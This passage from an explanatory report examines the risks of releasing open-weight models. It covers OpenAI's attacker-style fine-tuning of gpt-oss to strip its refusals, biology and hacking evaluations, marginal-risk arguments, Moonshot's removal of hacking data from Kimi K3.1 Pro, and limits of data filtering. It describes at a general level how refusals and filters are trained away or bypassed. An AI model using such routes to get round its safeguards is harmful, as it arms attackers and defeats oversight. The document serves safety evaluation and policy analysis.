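On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the others. OpenAI's o3 is a closed model below the High level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found the two models about equal on average. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. The table compares people's scores on OpenAI's tests with those of the models, including o3 and several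 open models.

| Test | Human score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The models were better at answering questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice would probably need more help with troubleshooting, so this weakness supports OpenAI's conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion depend on a few troubleshooting tests.

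The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

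### What the test left out

OpenAI had also used only about half of the text in several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so leaving out half of the text had made no substantial difference.

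This result may be compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models did little better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every relevant document they could find, whereas half of a biology dataset probably still covers most of the subject. The gpt-oss models were also much more capable than theirs, and the two OpenAI models may have differed in ways other than their biology data.

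Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is reasonable for text like the half OpenAI left out, but it does not follow for the documents that the CBRN filter removed. The team never trained the model on those documents, and they acknowledge that doing so might have produced further gains. The study therefore does not measure how much the filter contributed or how long its protection would last. This is the study's most serious omission, because the filter was the only safeguard that an attacker could not simply switch off or train away with a reward for compliance.

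OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft and unpublished details of the fine-tuning, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and built a new test from procedures that are not online.

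OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting the reviewers' other three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts on every test and choose the best, but OpenAI expected little improvement from this. Another was to drop the test on published procedures from the criteria for the High level, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it provided evidence that no other test did. Since every model scored below the experts on this test, keeping it made a finding of High less likely.

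The reviewers' remaining proposal was to calculate how well an attacker would do by putting most questions to a stronger closed model and using gpt-oss only for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would reveal little. That is probably true, but it shows a weakness of the stand-ins. An open model may be most useful to an attacker for the requests that a closed one refuses, and a test made of harmless questions contains few of them.

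### Marginal risk

OpenAI argued for release partly on the grounds that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had. This is an argument about marginal risk. In terms of capability, one could write the amount a new model adds as

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\; c_{\text{new}} - \max(c_{\text{open}},\,c_{\text{closed}})\big)$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ is what an attacker could get from the new model after fine-tuning it, $c_{\text{open}}$ is what they could get from the best existing open model, and $c_{\text{closed}}$ is what they could get from closed models despite the safeguards around them.

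For biology, OpenAI's evidence that $\Delta$ was small is fairly good. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so their comparison understates $c_{\text{open}}$ and, if anything, overstates $\Delta$. The baseline also rose during the study. The team first compared gpt-oss mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored three to five points lower on SecureBio's tests. Then two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out and did about as well as gpt-oss.

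For cybersecurity, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later published scores for several open models. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, which uses flaws in real web applications, the scores were 42.2% and 36.0%. So gpt-oss may have added more in cybersecurity than in biology. These scores don't show that releasing it was dangerous, since OpenAI considered every model it had tested well below the High level in cybersecurity.

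Test scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one data-centre processor, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model, had less than 5% as many downloads a month after release as gpt-oss had at the same point. Two models with equal scores can therefore add very different amounts to what people can do in practice.

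A more general problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each beat the previous one by three points, attackers gain 30 points even though no developer added more than three. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. An absolute limit would eventually require some developer to withhold its model's weights, even if a competitor had just published a model almost as capable.

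### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models determines how long a safeguard on a closed model can keep a capability from the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag as the time an open model took to match an earlier frontier score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months.

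The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That July, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. General benchmarks had placed K3 close to the best closed models, but in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never achieved full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average.

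The evaluators also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows only that K3 could break into small, poorly protected systems when someone had given it a way in. Still, a year earlier, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete OpenAI's different set of simulated attacks without hints.

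Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had to switch off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, but did not have to do so for K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so those answers would include few on that subject. If this is right, Anthropic's inference filter also filtered a competitor's training data. The benefit would be accidental, and a developer could undo it by training the model on its own security tasks.

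### Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed

Further training could quickly remove this weakness, as Moonshot found with its next model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. As the company increased this training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its midtraining data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general programming data.

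Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. Each had up to three attempts per task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released version was still substantially better than Kimi K3.

The small effect is roughly what earlier experiments would suggest. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times less effective when it began after the first 40% of pretraining, and Moonshot's filter began later than that. The model had presumably already learned a lot about security from K3's original training data. Some of its security skill probably also comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of realistic programming tasks, just behind Anthropic's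 Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The comparison tested both versions as Moonshot had trained them, so it does not show how fast adversarial fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. That speed hardly matters for this model, because even irreversible filtering would deny an attacker only 9.5 points on this test.

OpenAI fine-tuned its model as an attacker might, but never measured what its CBRN filter had removed. Moonshot measured the effect of its filter by training with and without it, but its evidence does not include an attacker-style fine-tuning test. An outsider judging a filtered release would need both results for the same subject.

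Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not argue that filtering alone made the release safe.

This marginal-risk argument uses a different baseline from OpenAI's and is weaker. Developers of closed models screen requests, check identities and ban accounts, so an attacker cannot use everything those models are capable of. Unless these safeguards have no effect, an open model that trails the closed ones can still add to what an attacker can do. Suppose the new model scores 80 on some test of hacking, the best earlier open model 60 and the best closed model 90, but safeguards limit an attacker to 50 with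 the closed model. Publishing the new model then raises the score available to an attacker from 60 to 80, even though it is ten points behind the best closed model.

Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. This argument has some merit, because restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing reach only some of the organisations that need such tools. However, attackers can also use open models to examine those old systems.

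### Benefits, and a release that nobody can recall

The other benefits of open weights are considerable. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under terms that let the communities that supplied the recordings keep them. East African farmers can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines by running a model there. OpenAI's model card lists privacy and cost as reasons open models could matter in global health.

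Research also depends on open weights. Nearly all the independent tests of unlearning and tamper resistance described earlier required access to a model's weights. Qi and colleagues needed that access to show that TAR's protection was weaker than its developers had reported.

Open weights also increase competition. Mozilla found that the best open model came within three points of the leading closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price. Publishing the weights can also help the developer commercially. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could supply that capacity and distribute the model for Moonshot.

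No government or company can withdraw a published model. This protects its users from a suspension like Anthropic's in June, but it also means nobody can undo a mistaken release. The Decoder quotes a warning from the AI Security Institute that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A closed model's developer can respond to a new jailbreak within weeks, but an open model's developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, which attackers have no reason to do.

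Governments have so far left most of these decisions to developers. The US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws, AsiaOne reports.

Outsiders can also check very little of what a developer says about its data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Researchers can test and retrain a downloaded model, but they can't tell how much filtering achieved because, as with Evo 2, they have no unfiltered version for comparison.

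Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open weights. The project's own experiments showed that attackers can get around it by fine-tuning a filtered model or giving it the missing documents. But O'Brien thinks the paper was too optimistic, because it emphasised what filtering could do more than how an attacker could get around it.

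O'Brien also now gives less weight to the paper's point that people could read the same documents without the model. The point made more sense for chatbots than for agents that work for hours unsupervised. O'Brien can already program but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An attacker with the right documents might similarly benefit from a model that could apply them.

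One reply to O'Brien was that few open-model developers say much about filtering. The charge doesn't quite apply to OpenAI or Moonshot either, since both gave other reasons for releasing their models. But news reports on K3.1 Pro led with the claim that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability, and mentioned only further down that it still solved 81% of the tasks.

O'Brien does not want open models to disappear, partly because independent safety researchers need them, but thinks their developers have neglected to look for safeguards that survive retraining and should invest in finding them immediately. Wallace and colleagues had anticipated the problem when they defended the release of gpt-oss. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level, and developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely.
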